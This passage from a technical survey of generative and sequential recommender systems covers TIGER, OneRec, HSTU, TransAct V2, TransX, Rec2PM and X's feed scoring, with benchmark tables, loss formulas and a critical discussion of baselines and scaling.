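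The TIGER paper copied its SASRec scores from an earlier paper, which had trained SASRec with the original 2018 loss, binary cross-entropy with one random negative. TIGER was trained with a full softmax over its code values. Because the losses differed, the comparison had the same flaw as the early ones between SASRec and BERT4Rec.

Gusak, who also led the *Time to Split* study, returned to the question with a colleague. Gusak and Frolov (2026), in *Codebook-Based Semantic IDs in Generative Recommendation*, took the public code of TIGER and five later generative recommenders, left each test set-up as it was, and retrained only SASRec, with cross-entropy over the whole catalogue. These are the NDCG@10 scores on Amazon Beauty:

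| Generative model | SASRec as first published beside it | Generative model's score | SASRec, full cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIGER | 0.0318 | 0.0384 | 0.0516 |
| LETTER | 0.0313 | 0.0418 | 0.0574 |
| RPG | 0.0318 | 0.0464 | 0.0574 |
| EAGER | 0.0318 | 0.0525 | 0.0574 |
| LIGER | 0.0218 | 0.0402 | 0.0565 |
| OpenOneRec | 0.0289 | 0.0545 | 0.0576 |

With the stronger loss, SASRec beat all six, by 6 to 41%. The figure 0.0318 appears three times in the second column, and papers still copy it. *Structure-Aligned History Learning with Subspace-Structured Semantic IDs for Generative Recommendation* (October 2026) lists all twelve SASRec scores from Rajput and colleagues' table.

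Beauty has only 12,101 products, so a model can score all of them with little compute and doesn't need semantic IDs. The retrained SASRec removes the offline evidence that TIGER was more accurate on small catalogues. That result is weak evidence about a catalogue of a billion products, where nobody can train SASRec with full cross-entropy.

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a wider test in *What Makes a Good Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation?*, using larger logs split at the same point in time for every user. They compared SASRec with eleven generative systems, again on NDCG@10.

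| Log | SASRec | TIGER | Best generative system | Generative systems ahead of SASRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Video Games | 0.0152 | 0.0272 | 0.0301 (RPG) | 9 of 11 |
| MicroLens (short videos) | 0.0156 | 0.0089 | 0.0189 (SEATER) | 3 of 11 |
| Yelp | 0.0177 | 0.0172 | 0.0232 (LETTER with TIGER) | 6 of 11 |

No system was best in every test, and TIGER ranged from 79% better than SASRec to 43% worse. Chen and colleagues mostly used each original paper's training recipe. For SASRec this probably means the weak loss, in which case the last column overstates how well the generative systems do against it.

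Generative models do better on Kuaishou's own data. In *GEMs* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a TIGER model that read the latest 1,024 actions placed the true video in its top 100 in 12.8% of cases, against 10.1% for its closest rival, a retrieval model called GRank. GRank led in the top 1,000, with 31.8% against 28.5%. The paper comes from Kuaishou and uses both models as baselines for its own system.

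Codes and item vectors may work best together. *Understanding Semantic IDs* (2026) describes a way to feed item rankings from another model into TIGER's code generation without retraining the decoder. On baby-product data, SASRec's rankings raised TIGER's NDCG@10 by 24%. In *Beyond Semantic IDs* (2026), TIGER generated 100 candidates from MovieLens-1M and SASRec ranked them. Together they reached a Recall@10 of 0.286, compared with 0.280 when SASRec ranked every film.

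### OneRec writes a whole list

TIGER was a retrieval model, so a service would still have needed a ranking stage after it. Deng and colleagues built OneRec to replace every stage of Kuaishou's recommendation system with one network. A next-item model suggests each video without regard to the others, so the top five may be near-duplicates, and services add hand-written rules for variety. OneRec instead generates a session of five videos as one sequence of 15 code pieces, with a marker before each video, so the third video's code, for example, depends on the first two.

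The encoder reads the codes of the last 256 videos that the user watched properly, liked or shared, or that led the user to follow the creator. The decoder learns to reproduce logged sessions that Deng and colleagues selected as good, using criteria such as at least five videos actually watched, a long enough total viewing time, and likes or shares.

Imitating good sessions teaches the model nothing about bad ones. Language-model developers solve this with pairs of answers that people have compared, but a video app shows one list per request and never finds out how the user would have reacted to another. Deng and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a reward model, to estimate how long a user would watch a given list and how likely the user is to like a video or follow its creator. OneRec then trains on comparisons among its own outputs:

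1. The current model $M_t$ generates 128 lists for a user by beam search.
2. The reward model scores them all.
3. The highest-scoring list becomes the winner $S^w$ and the lowest-scoring one the loser $S^l$.
4. Training adjusts the next model, $M_{t+1}$, to make the winner more likely and the loser less likely than before.

The loss for step 4 is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from language models:

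$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{M_{t+1}(S^w \mid H)}{M_t(S^w \mid H)} - \beta \log \frac{M_{t+1}(S^l \mid H)}{M_t(S^l \mid H)} \right)$$

$H$ is the user's history and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta = 1$ and the new model doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the loss falls to 0.22. The loser is a hard negative because it comes from the model's own beam, which means the model gave it a high probability. Generating 128 lists takes a lot of computation, so OneRec does this for only 1% of the training data. Raising the share to 5% took five times the computation and improved the results very little.

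Deng and colleagues gave OneRec 1% of Kuaishou's main traffic and compared it with the existing multi-stage system.

| Version of OneRec | Total watch time | Average view duration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion weights | +0.57% | +4.26% |
| 1 billion weights | +1.21% | +5.01% |
| 1 billion weights, preference training | +1.68% | +6.56% |

The offline results are less convincing because Deng and colleagues scored OneRec with the same reward model that preference training had optimised it for. By that model's estimate, preference training raised the chance of a like for the best list from 0.066 to 0.120. But Deng and colleagues report that in the live test OneRec was weak on interactions such as likes.

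By June 2025 OneRec handled about a quarter of Kuaishou's recommendation requests. According to its technical report, OneRec increased time spent in the app by 0.54% on Kuaishou and 1.24% on Kuaishou Lite, a lighter version, and cut running costs to 10.6% of the old pipeline's. Costs fell partly because the old pipeline had used over half of its serving resources to move and store data. Kuaishou measured these results itself, and it compared two whole systems, so the effect of generating codes can't be separated from that of a larger model or the new training signal.

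The second version dropped the encoder. In the first, processing the user's history took 97.66% of the computation and generating the codes took the rest, according to the same team's calculations in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025). The new decoder uses a lightly processed version of the history directly. In a model with a billion weights, this cut the computation from 204 to 19 billion operations per example, while the final training loss barely changed, from 3.26 to 3.27.

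Because a model can learn to exploit errors in a reward model, the second version also trains on real users' reactions. It corrects watch time for video length, since even a bored viewer spends more seconds on a long video. Time in the app rose by a further 0.47% on Kuaishou and 0.74% on Kuaishou Lite.

### Predicting the action as well as the item

TIGER predicts which item comes next but not whether the person will click on it or buy it. Several models of 2026 predict both. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Generative Recommendation via Simple Categorical User Sequence Compression*, write the target as a joint probability of the next item $i$ and the next action type $a$:

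$$P(i_{t+1}, a_{t+1} \mid (i_1, a_1), \dots, (i_t, a_t), u)$$

where $u$ is the user. If a model gives shoe B a probability of 0.3 as the next item, and a purchase a probability of 0.05 once the item is shoe B, the joint probability of buying shoe B next is 0.015. Liu, Fan and colleagues follow HSTU, an earlier large recommender, in laying out the history as alternating tokens: shoe A, click, shoe B, click, and so on. Their loss is the sum of two parts. One compares the true next item with 200 sampled negatives, and the other is cross-entropy over the action types.

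Alternating item and action tokens doubles the length of the input and so quadruples the computation needed for attention. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Behavioral Intensity and Transitions for Generative Recommendation*, avoid this by adding the action's embedding to the item's, which keeps one token per action. Their model, BITRec, processes casual actions such as clicks separately from committed ones such as adding to the basket, so that 20 clicks don't outweigh one addition to the basket. It also learns a matrix of relations between action types, so adding to the basket can count for more than a later click when the model predicts a purchase. The table gives NDCG@10 on two shopping logs.

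| Model | RetailRocket, 2 actions per user | Taobao, 101 actions per user |
|---|---|---|
| GRU4Rec | 0.0507 | 0.0152 |
| SASRec | 0.0550 | 0.0178 |
| MBGen, alternating item and action tokens | 0.0518 | 0.0092 |
| BITRec | 0.0552 | 0.0209 |

BITRec improved on SASRec by 17% on Taobao and by almost nothing on RetailRocket, where most histories are too short to contain a pattern of actions. MBGen, a generative model from 2024 that also uses action types, did worse than SASRec on both logs and scored about half as much on Taobao, so knowing action types does not guarantee better predictions. BITRec also stores a vector for every item. On Taobao's 4.2 million items it has 539 million weights, nearly all of them in the table of item vectors. Semantic IDs avoid the need for such a large table.

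*OxygenREC-v2* (2026) describes a model that takes the action type as an instruction. The service chooses click, basket or order and passes a token for that choice to the decoder, and the model generates a list of $N$ items suited to that action as $3N$ code pieces. *From Tokens to Behaviors* (2026) extends semantic IDs to whole trajectories of future behaviour. This returns to sequence-to-sequence prediction in the strict sense, where the output is several future actions.

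### Invalid codes, new items, wide beams and popular codes

TIGER generates invalid codes, which match no item, more often in longer lists. They made up 0.1% to 1.6% of its top 10, depending on the log, and 0.3% to 6% of its top 20. Rajput and colleagues suggest generating more codes than needed and discarding the invalid ones, or falling back on items whose codes start with the same pieces. A trie prevents invalid codes altogether, but Gusak and Frolov note that making one run fast on graphics processors takes considerable engineering.

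Items also rarely get the same code. With three codebooks of 256 entries, Chen and colleagues found collision rates of 1.3 to 2.5% on catalogues of 14,000 to 25,000 items. TIGER separates items that do collide by adding an arbitrary number, though, and *MMGRec* (2024) points out that a Transformer has trouble predicting a token without meaning.

Every model that learns one vector per item handles new items poorly, because an item nobody has clicked has no trained vector. Semantic IDs help because a new shoe gets a code from its description and shares pieces of that code with older shoes. To test this, Rajput and colleagues removed 5% of the test items from the Beauty training data. TIGER had not been trained on these items' complete codes, so a separate rule added any of them whose first three pieces matched a generated code, up to a fraction of the list that someone has to choose. With that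 fraction at 10%, TIGER found the right item more often than a search for the most similar descriptions, at every list length they tried. This improvement depended on the rule applied to the model's output.

Codes also become outdated when they are fixed once, as in TIGER, while catalogues and tastes change. Gusak and Frolov say it is still unclear how quickly this happens in a working service. Some newer systems rebuild codes from streaming data, but codes that change are harder to store and to check against a trie.

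A wide beam takes more compute, and it is needed mostly because of the first piece. If every partial code in the beam starts with the wrong piece, later pieces cannot recover the right item. Deng and colleagues used entropy, which is zero when the model is certain, to measure OneRec's uncertainty at each step. Entropy was 6.00 for the first piece, 3.71 for the second and 0.05 for the third. OneRec serves users with a beam of 128. Rajput and colleagues acknowledge that beam search can make TIGER slower than an approximate search over item vectors.

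RPG predicts all the pieces at once, so it does not discard candidates based on their first pieces, as beam search does. It performed best overall in Chen and colleagues' test. *Beyond Semantic IDs* describes another remedy, which is to generate a continuous vector instead of a code and look up the items nearest to it. On three small logs, SASRec's Recall@10 when reordering 100 candidates found this way was 98 to 102% of its Recall@10 when ranking the whole catalogue.

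Uneven use of codes is the best-measured weakness of these models and possibly the least harmful. Residual quantisation tends to crowd many items into a few codes, a pattern researchers call the hourglass. On Amazon's video games, TIGER used the 256 entries in its first codebook so unevenly that they were only as varied as 143 equally used entries. OneRec avoids this with balanced clustering, which puts the same number of videos in every group. A similar clustering method raised the video games figure to 251, but across three logs Chen and colleagues found practically no correlation between balance and accuracy (−0.02). A training penalty on uneven codes clearly improved the balance but changed NDCG@10 by at most 0.002. That could matter on scores of 0.01 to 0.03, but the change did not reliably favour the balanced codes.

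## Larger models and longer histories in production, 2022 to 2026

TIGER and OneRec changed the form of a recommender's output. Other large services kept scoring items, but with larger models and longer user histories. They also had to decide which future actions to predict, because a service may use a prediction hours after computing it, when the user has already taken their next action.

### The next action or the next four weeks

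More than 400 million people a month use Pinterest to find and save images. *PinnerFormer* (Pancha, Leskovec and colleagues, 2022) describes a Transformer that condenses a person's actions over the past year into one vector, which many of Pinterest's other models use as an input. A person may take tens or hundreds of actions a day, so recomputing the vector after each one would take a lot of computation. PinnerFormer runs once a day, and only for people who were active the day before.

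Accurately predicting the very next click adds little to a vector that is computed overnight and used the next evening. Pancha and colleagues therefore trained PinnerFormer to predict any positive action in the days ahead. The positive actions are saving a Pin, looking at it closely for more than ten seconds, and visiting its link for more than ten seconds.

The "dense all-action" loss picks random positions in a user's history and trains the vector at each one to predict a randomly chosen positive action from the following weeks. If the 3rd, 8th and 12th actions after the latest position are positive, the target for that position could be any of the three. Next-action training would learn nothing from that position, because the next action is not positive. The training window is 28 days, according to *Rethinking Personalized Ranking at Pinterest* (2022), although the team judges the vector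 on its predictions for the next 14 days.

The loss is a softmax over the true Pin $p$ and sampled negatives $n_j$, with a correction for how often each Pin turns up in a batch:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(u,p) - \log Q(p)}}{e^{s(u,p) - \log Q(p)} + \sum_j e^{s(u,n_j) - \log Q(n_j)}}$$

Here $s$ is the score and $Q$ is the probability that a Pin appears in the batch. Without the correction, popular Pins would serve as negatives so often that training would push their scores too low. If one Pin is ten times as likely to appear as another, the correction subtracts 2.3 more from its score during training.

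Pinterest has used PinnerFormer in production since autumn 2021. In offline tests, its all-action objective nearly halved the accuracy gap between a vector computed daily and one recomputed after every action.

### Next-action prediction inside a ranking model

A vector computed once a day doesn't reflect what someone did five minutes ago, so Pinterest's home page also uses a ranking model that takes recent actions as direct input and estimates how likely the person is to save, click or hide each candidate Pin. *TransAct V2* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the history this model uses from hundreds of actions to around 10,000.

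For each candidate, TransAct V2 searches the user's history for actions on the most similar Pins and adds the latest actions, whatever they were about. If the candidate were a pair of shoelaces, the search would keep the clicks on running shoes and probably drop the water bottle. A two-layer Transformer with 64-dimensional vectors then processes only the 192 selected actions, because running attention over all 10,000 for every candidate would be too slow.

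Xia and colleagues added a second task, in which the vector at each recent position must score the next Pin the person engaged with above a set of negatives. For the negatives, they tried either Pins from another user's history or impressions the person had ignored. The table shows the change in how many of the top three Pins people saved or hid, compared with a model that reads no action history.

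| Model | Saves | Hides |
|---|---|---|
| TransAct, recent actions only | +7.7% | −6.9% |
| With next-action task, other users' Pins as negatives | +8.4% | −8.6% |
| With next-action task, ignored impressions as negatives | +8.9% | −9.1% |
| TransAct V2, which adds the long history | +13.3% | −11.3% |

The long history helped more than the next-action task did, including for saves in live tests. Compared with the existing TransAct, adding the task alone cut hides by 6.3% and had no statistically significant effect on saves. The full model raised saves by 6.4%, cut hides by 12.8% and increased time in the app by 1.4%. Xia and colleagues consider a 1% rise in saves substantial.

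Serving the model took as much work as designing it. In a simulation of peak traffic, the engineers cut the delay for the slowest 1% of requests by a factor of 250. Most of the reduction came from shorter queues, as the Transformer's own calculation became only about twice as fast. One helpful change was sending each person's history to the graphics processor once per request instead of once per candidate.

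### HSTU turns ranking into a sequence task

TransAct V2 still feeds a larger network that also uses many other features. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a model at Meta that does without most of this. Conventional industrial rankers rely on thousands of hand-designed features, such as a person's past click rate on a topic, and most of these rankers improve little with more computing power. Zhai and colleagues reasoned that a model reading the whole history could work out such counts and ratios itself, so they dropped the numerical features and turned the others into tokens in one time-ordered sequence.

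Their model, HSTU (Hierarchical Sequential Transduction Unit), alternates items and actions when it ranks. Suppose a shop shows a visitor shoe A, a cap and shoe B, and the visitor clicks on the shoes only:

| Position | Input token | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | shoe A | click |
| 2 | click | none |
| 3 | cap | no click |
| 4 | no click | none |
| 5 | shoe B | click |
| 6 | click | none |

The item enters the sequence before the response to it, so every layer can compare shoe B with the whole history before the model predicts a click. SASRec makes that comparison only at the end, with a dot product. For retrieval, HSTU merges each item with its action into one token and predicts the next item, but only where the person responded positively to that next item. The token for shoe A would have no target, because the next item was the cap, which the visitor ignored.

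HSTU is sequence-to-sequence in the loose sense, since it does not feed its outputs back in as inputs. The other generation models that *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) compares all do.

Its attention layer also differs from a Transformer's:

$$Y = f\big(\text{Norm}\left(\phi(QK^{\top} + r)\,V\right) \odot U\big)$$

The term $r$ adjusts each score for the distance between two tokens in position and in time, $U$ is a gate computed from the input, and $f$ is a linear layer. The function $\phi(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$ replaces the softmax. If three past items each match the current one with a score of 2, a softmax over them gives each a weight of 0.33, and the weights add up to 1 however many matches there are. With $\phi$, each item gets 1.76 and the three together get 5.28, so the total reflects how often the person has shown this interest.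 A later normalisation step keeps training stable but rescales the result, so information about the count can remain only in the relative sizes of its entries.

On synthetic data in which new items kept appearing, a version of HSTU without the softmax placed the true item in its top ten 8.9% of the time, compared with 6.2% for the same version with a softmax and 4.4% for a standard Transformer.

Training on whole user sequences made the larger model practical. Industrial rankers usually treat every impression as a separate training example and process the history again each time. For a person with 1,000 actions, that means processing 1,000 prefixes, which takes about 334 million comparisons between positions. One pass over the whole sequence trains on every action with a million comparisons. Zhai and colleagues also shorten most long histories at random. One of their settings cuts a history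 of 4,096 items, when that is the maximum length, to 776 items about 96% of the time.

HSTU ran 5 to 15 times faster than an optimised Transformer on sequences of 8,192 tokens. On synthetic and public data, it beat its baselines by up to 65.8% in NDCG. In live tests at Meta, a version with 1.5 trillion parameters improved the main metrics by 12.4% over the existing system. Most of those parameters are almost certainly item embeddings, so the total is a poor guide to the size of the network that reads the history. Zhai and colleagues also found that quality rose as a power law of training compute across three orders of magnitude, which had not been true of conventional rankers.

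### Tasks with different ceilings

Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, tested at Netflix whether a larger model helps every task. They varied the backbone, the part of the network that reads the history, from 2 million to 1 billion parameters and kept the data, item vocabulary and embedding size fixed. Each production training cycle covers 2 trillion behaviour tokens, where a single token holds an event's action, context and title.

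Earlier work on generative recommenders had fitted accuracy as a straight line against the logarithm of model size, which has no upper limit. The Netflix team instead fitted a curve that levels off:

$$P(N) = P_0 - \left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{-a}$$

$P$ is the MRR, $N$ is the number of backbone parameters and $P_0$ is the ceiling. If $a$ were 0.3, making the model ten times as large would halve the gap between its MRR and the ceiling. The text gives a ceiling for each task but no values for $N_0$ and $a$.

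| Task | Fitted ceiling (MRR) | Gain from the large model | MRR lost when predictions are 48 hours old |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: long-term taste | 0.311 | 22.5% | at most 4% |
| B: short-term engagement | 0.604 | 11.3% | 41% |
| C: driven by timing and availability | 1.075 | 7.4% | 18% |

Task B is already close to its estimated ceiling, so a larger model alone would probably add little. Long-term taste is the hardest to predict and had the most relative room to improve. The estimated ceiling for task C is above 1, which is impossible for MRR, and Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya attribute the excess to estimation error. The levelling curve fitted all three tasks better than a straight line, with 15 to 62% less error, but it has one more adjustable parameter, which makes a closer fit easier.

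The gains in the table come from a week in which the models made predictions for a million users without affecting what those users saw. The gains are differences between two complete systems. The 1-billion-parameter model also had a different loss, a different training target and better handling of new titles, so its size was only one possible cause of its lead.

The last column shows why it matters which future a model is trained to predict. Netflix, like many services, stores predictions and reuses them, so a person may have already watched the predicted title by the time the service uses the prediction. Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya therefore trained the model on several future titles at once, and halved a title's weight for every hour until the person watched it. A title watched after three hours counts an eighth as much as one watched immediately.

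With predictions 48 hours old, training on five future titles raised MRR by 22 to 28% on all three tasks. When the service computed predictions on request, the same change improved predictions of long-term taste by about 20% but worsened results on tasks B and C. A one-hour half-life gives almost no weight to anything two days ahead, so the improvement may come less from matching the 48-hour delay than from accepting several plausible titles in any order.

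### Why plain Transformers level off on behaviour logs

*From Language to Behavior* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why Transformers that keep improving on text soon stop improving on action sequences. Clicks are noisier than words, and some are accidental. Two neighbouring actions may be seconds or days apart. A language model also has a training target at every word, whereas an advertising model learns mainly from purchases, which are rare.

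The researchers, at TikTok's owner ByteDance, also found a problem they call sequence starvation. A typical ranker combines the action history with many other features, and training can reduce the loss through those features while barely adjusting the encoder that reads the history. In their tests, giving a plain Transformer up to 16,000 past actions brought almost no benefit until they added a second loss, which trained the model to predict purchases without the user's other features. In their own model, this second loss more than tripled the training signal reaching the history encoder, even at a tenth of the main loss's weight.

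ReST adds two gates to each attention layer. One can shrink an unreliable action's value before the weighted sum, and the other controls how much the sum changes the current vector. Some attention heads measure the distance between actions in elapsed time instead of position, at scales from seconds to weeks. Each layer contributes almost nothing at first and gains influence during training, which makes deep networks easier to train.

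Chen, Yu and colleagues fitted the gain in AUC over ByteDance's production model as a function of $F$, the billions of operations spent on the history:

| Model | Fitted gain in AUC (%) | Measured gain, small version | Measured gain, large version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReST | $0.626\,F^{0.101}$ | 0.67% | 0.92% |
| Plain Transformer | $0.491\,F^{0.090}$ | 0.53% | 0.70% |
| HSTU | $0.461\,F^{0.088}$ | 0.51% | 0.61% |

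The exponents are nearly equal, so ReST's advantage is mostly a higher starting level. Ten times the computation increases ReST's gain by 26% and the plain Transformer's by 23%. ReST's scaling advantage is clearer when only one dimension grows. The plain Transformer improved little beyond 8 layers and HSTU little beyond 16, and both levelled off at vectors of 256 numbers, while ReST kept improving. HSTU's last place suggests that Meta's design doesn't automatically carry over to a ranker that predicts purchases, although Chen, Yu and colleagues ran it as a baseline for their own model.

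Latency is a separate limit. Suppose encoding a user's history takes 100 units of compute and decoding each candidate takes 1. A ranker that runs both steps for each of 500 candidates uses 50,500 units per request. ReST runs the encoder once and the decoder 500 times, which would use 600. In practice, reusing the encoded history cut the sequence model's compute by a factor of up to 20. In a one-week test on TikTok's shopping adverts, ReST raised advertiser value, a revenue-related measure, by 11.9% while handling 99% of requests within 50 milliseconds.

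### TransX moves the history encoder out of the request

LinkedIn had run into the same latency problem when it tried Pinterest's TransAct. The model improved accuracy, but longer sequences made training and serving much slower (*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, 2026). In *TransX*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe an encoder-decoder that does the heavy computation entirely outside the request.

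The encoder reads up to 180 days of what a person did across LinkedIn, including searches and profile views. The service runs it shortly after new actions arrive and stores the result. The decoder takes the candidates for one request and predicts an action for each, such as a click or a dismissal. It treats them independently, so no prediction depends on an earlier one:

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_m \mid x_1, \dots, x_m, H) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(y_i \mid x_i, H)$$

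Here $x_i$ describes candidate $i$, $y_i$ is the person's response and $H$ is the stored history. Each candidate attends to only the ten latest actions and one summary of all earlier actions.

TransX reached an AUC of 0.862, against 0.860 for the best version of TransAct and 0.858 for a model similar to HSTU. Its main advantage is that it needs less computation, with about 60 million operations per candidate at request time against roughly 400 million for the other two. With 500 candidates, storing the encoded history and reusing parts of the attention calculation cut the delay for the slowest 1% of requests by 83%.

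Letting each candidate attend to the full history instead of only ten actions raised AUC by 4.5%, a gain that Xu, Fang and colleagues call marginal. If that percentage refers to AUC itself, the gain is larger than TransX's lead over LinkedIn's production model, which had an AUC of 0.846.

In a test that split traffic evenly, TransX raised clicks by 6.0%, conversions by 4.4% and daily active users by 0.26% compared with the older kind of ranker with hand-designed features. The *TransX Technical Report* (2026), published in October, gives almost the same gains in clicks and conversions, 6.02% and 4.45%, but calls the baseline a sequential model, so it is unclear how strong the baseline was. The report also describes separate tests in which a retrieval version raised clicks by 2.96% and a ranking version raised conversions by 1.33%.

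### Old history returns to a recurrent state

TransX stores vectors for individual recent actions. Other researchers compress a user's older actions into a few vectors and update these vectors as new actions arrive, much as a GRU updates its state.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Preference Memory for Efficient Long-Sequence Generative Recommendation*, built such a model, Rec2PM, at Tencent and Tsinghua University. It divides the history into segments of 200 actions. After each segment, a Transformer reads the old memory $M_{k-1}$, the new segment $S_k$ and a few learned query vectors $Q$, and its outputs at the query positions become the new memory:

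$$M_k = \text{Encoder}([M_{k-1}; S_k; Q])$$

To predict the next item, the model reads the memory and the current segment only.

Training this step by step would be as slow as training a GRU, because each memory depends on the one before. Rec2PM avoids this with a form of teacher forcing. In the first pass, the model produces a reference memory for every segment directly from the full history. In the second, it processes all the segments in parallel, each starting from the reference memory of the segment before. An extra loss pulls each updated memory towards its reference.

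In use, the model reads its own earlier memories, so errors could build up as they do in other networks trained with teacher forcing. Chen, Wang and colleagues checked this by comparing segment-by-segment updates with compressing the old history in one step. The true item ranked first in 15.04% of cases with repeated updates and 15.05% with one-step compression. This suggests that little error built up, but the test involved only four updates, and a person with 10,000 actions would need about 50.

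The researchers used shoppers with at least 1,003 actions on the Japanese marketplace Mercari, and HSTU as the underlying network.

| Input | NDCG@10 | Time on the processor | Storage per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 200 actions | 0.269 | 9 ms | none |
| All 1,000 actions | 0.275 | 135 ms | none |
| Stored attention keys and values | 0.281 | 10 ms | 32 KB |
| Rec2PM | 0.287 | 10 ms | 1 KB |

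The storage column leaves out the raw actions, which all four methods need to some extent. The kilobyte holds a memory of four vectors with 64 numbers each, and a single vector did nearly as well. Chen, Wang and colleagues believe that a small memory helps because it forces the model to discard accidental clicks. On data from a commercial content service, Rec2PM ranked the true item in its top 1,000 more often than HSTU reading 2,048 actions, 33.1% of the time against 31.8%. HSTU reading only the latest 500 actions ranked it in the top ten slightly more often than Rec2PM, 2.12% against 2.08%.

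Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Recommendation for Long Term User Interest Via Personalization*, describe a method from Meta that is similar to the one in the table's third row. It adds a learned token to the end of each segment, and later segments can attend to that token but not to that segment's items. They calculate that for 1,280 actions in five segments, prediction takes about 24% as much computation as full attention. The service must store keys and values for every layer of the network, which explains the difference between 32 KB and 1 KB.

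Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *HyTRec*, keep ordinary attention for recent actions and mostly use linear attention for older ones. Linear attention replaces the comparison of every pair of actions with a matrix $S_t$ of fixed size:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\left(I - g_t \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}$$

The first part erases some of what the matrix holds under a key similar to $k_t$, and the second writes the new value $v_t$ there. If every quantity were a single number, with a key of 1 and $g_t = 1$, the rule would be the GRU's update, $(1-\beta_t)S_{t-1} + \beta_t v_t$. The gate $g_t$ depends partly on how long ago the action took place.

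HyTRec's results do not support the claim in the paper's introduction that the model consistently beats strong baselines. On Amazon's beauty products, HyTRec placed the true item in the top 500 more often than HSTU (66% against 58%), but its NDCG@500 was lower (0.348 against 0.448). HSTU also had the higher NDCG on the other two logs.

### From predicted actions to a feed

Ranking models such as TransAct V2 and TransX produce several probabilities per item, which a service must then turn into a single ranking. The social network X published code showing this step on 20 January 2026, ten days after Elon Musk promised it, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026).

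The feed collects posts from accounts the person follows and posts found elsewhere on the network. According to the description in xAI's *x algorithm*, a Transformer called Phoenix, adapted from the language model Grok-1, then predicts how likely the person is to respond to each post in various ways. The final score is a weighted sum of these probabilities:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{a} w_a\, P(a \mid \text{post}, \text{history})$$

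The developers say they removed every hand-designed feature, as Zhai and colleagues had largely done at Meta. Mintlify's documentation of the first version lists 14 predicted actions, including likes and replies. The published *Phoenix* (2026) code masks attention between candidate posts, so a post's probabilities do not depend on the other candidates.

The weights can matter as much as the predictions. Suppose the model gives one post a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, and another post 20% and 0.5%. With invented weights of 1 for a like and 10 for a reply, the first post scores 0.30 and the second 0.25. If the reply weight falls to 5, the second post ranks higher, with 0.225 to the first's 0.20, even though the predictions haven't changed.

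## Forecasting behaviour outside recommendation, 2019 to 2026

The networks that rank posts and products can also forecast behaviour outside recommendation, such as a customer's next card payment or a change of job. Most of these forecasts were used only in research, whereas police forces use predictive policing forecasts to help decide where officers patrol.

Outside recommendation, the vocabulary is often small. A model of life events may choose among 20 types and can score every one without negative sampling, whereas GRU4Rec chose among 37,483 products. But a few common events then make up much of the data, so a model that always predicts the most common one can look accurate. Timing matters more, because one life event may follow another within a month or after ten years. Horizons are also longer, and a model may have to generate many future events without seeing what the person actually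 did, so errors can build up as they do in translation.

### A customer's whole next basket

*Advanced Customer Activity Prediction based on Deep Hierarchic Encoder-Decoders* (Damian, Tapus and colleagues, 2019) adapts the three-part search-query model of Sordoni and colleagues, with baskets in place of queries, to predict everything a customer buys on the next visit. The first network, an LSTM, reads each basket in both directions, and the second also receives dates and a vector for the customer. The decoder, trained with teacher forcing, can generate a basket of any size.

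The public Ta-Feng log holds 817,741 transactions by 32,266 customers, covering 23,812 different products. Damian and colleagues tested on the last baskets of a random 30% of customers. Recall is the share of the real basket that the model predicted, precision is the share of predicted products that the customer bought, and F1 combines the two.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
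| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 0.095 | 0.278 | 0.141 |
| Encoder-decoder, smaller | 0.114 | 0.372 | 0.174 |
| Encoder-decoder, larger | 0.126 | 0.403 | 0.191 |

The larger model's scores are about what it would get by predicting five products for a customer who bought 16, with two of the five correct. The test left out the simplest baseline, a list of each customer's own most frequent purchases. That baseline might have done well, because people buy many of the same products repeatedly and a similar list had matched a GRU on the XING job adverts.

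Damian and colleagues also describe a version that predicts the time until the next purchase, but give no accuracy figures for it. Together the two forecasts could warn a retailer of shortages. The program adds up how much of each product it expects customers to buy each day and compares the totals with planned deliveries. If 40 packs of coffee are due on Thursday and the forecasts add up to 55, it raises an alert. Some mistakes about individual customers cancel out in the totals, but without a correction the totals would still fall well short of demand, because the predicted baskets are too small. Their size relative to real baskets is roughly recall divided by precision, or about 0.31.

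*Next basket prediction in a high dimensional setting* applies a GRU network to the same task for retailers with thousands of products.

### Browsing across tabs and websites

*A Click Sequence Model for Web Search* (2018) had already used an encoder-decoder with attention to predict whole sequences of clicks on search pages. But a single website's log misses the rest of a person's browsing. Someone planning a trip, for example, may compare flights on one site and hotels on another in separate tabs. Ou, Buschek and colleagues therefore recorded pages in the browser itself for *Modeling Web Browsing Behavior across Tabs and Websites* (2021), including tab switches and returns to earlier pages.

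Their encoder-decoder reads each page as a vector $U_t$ together with the time $d_t$ that the person spent on it. The time enters the update gate of a GRU-like unit:

$$Z_t = \sigma\left(P\,U_t + Q\,h_{t-1} + \frac{d_t}{d_t+1}\right)$$

In this version $Z_t$ is the share of the old state that the unit keeps, as in Cho's original GRU. If times are in seconds, a one-second visit adds 0.5 inside the gate and a one-minute visit adds 0.98. With the other terms at zero, the unit would keep 62% of its old state after the short visit and 73% after the long one. It would take in less from a page the longer someone stayed, the opposite of what one would expect. The time term has no weight that training could make negative. Ou and colleagues did not test the model without the time term, so its contribution is unknown.

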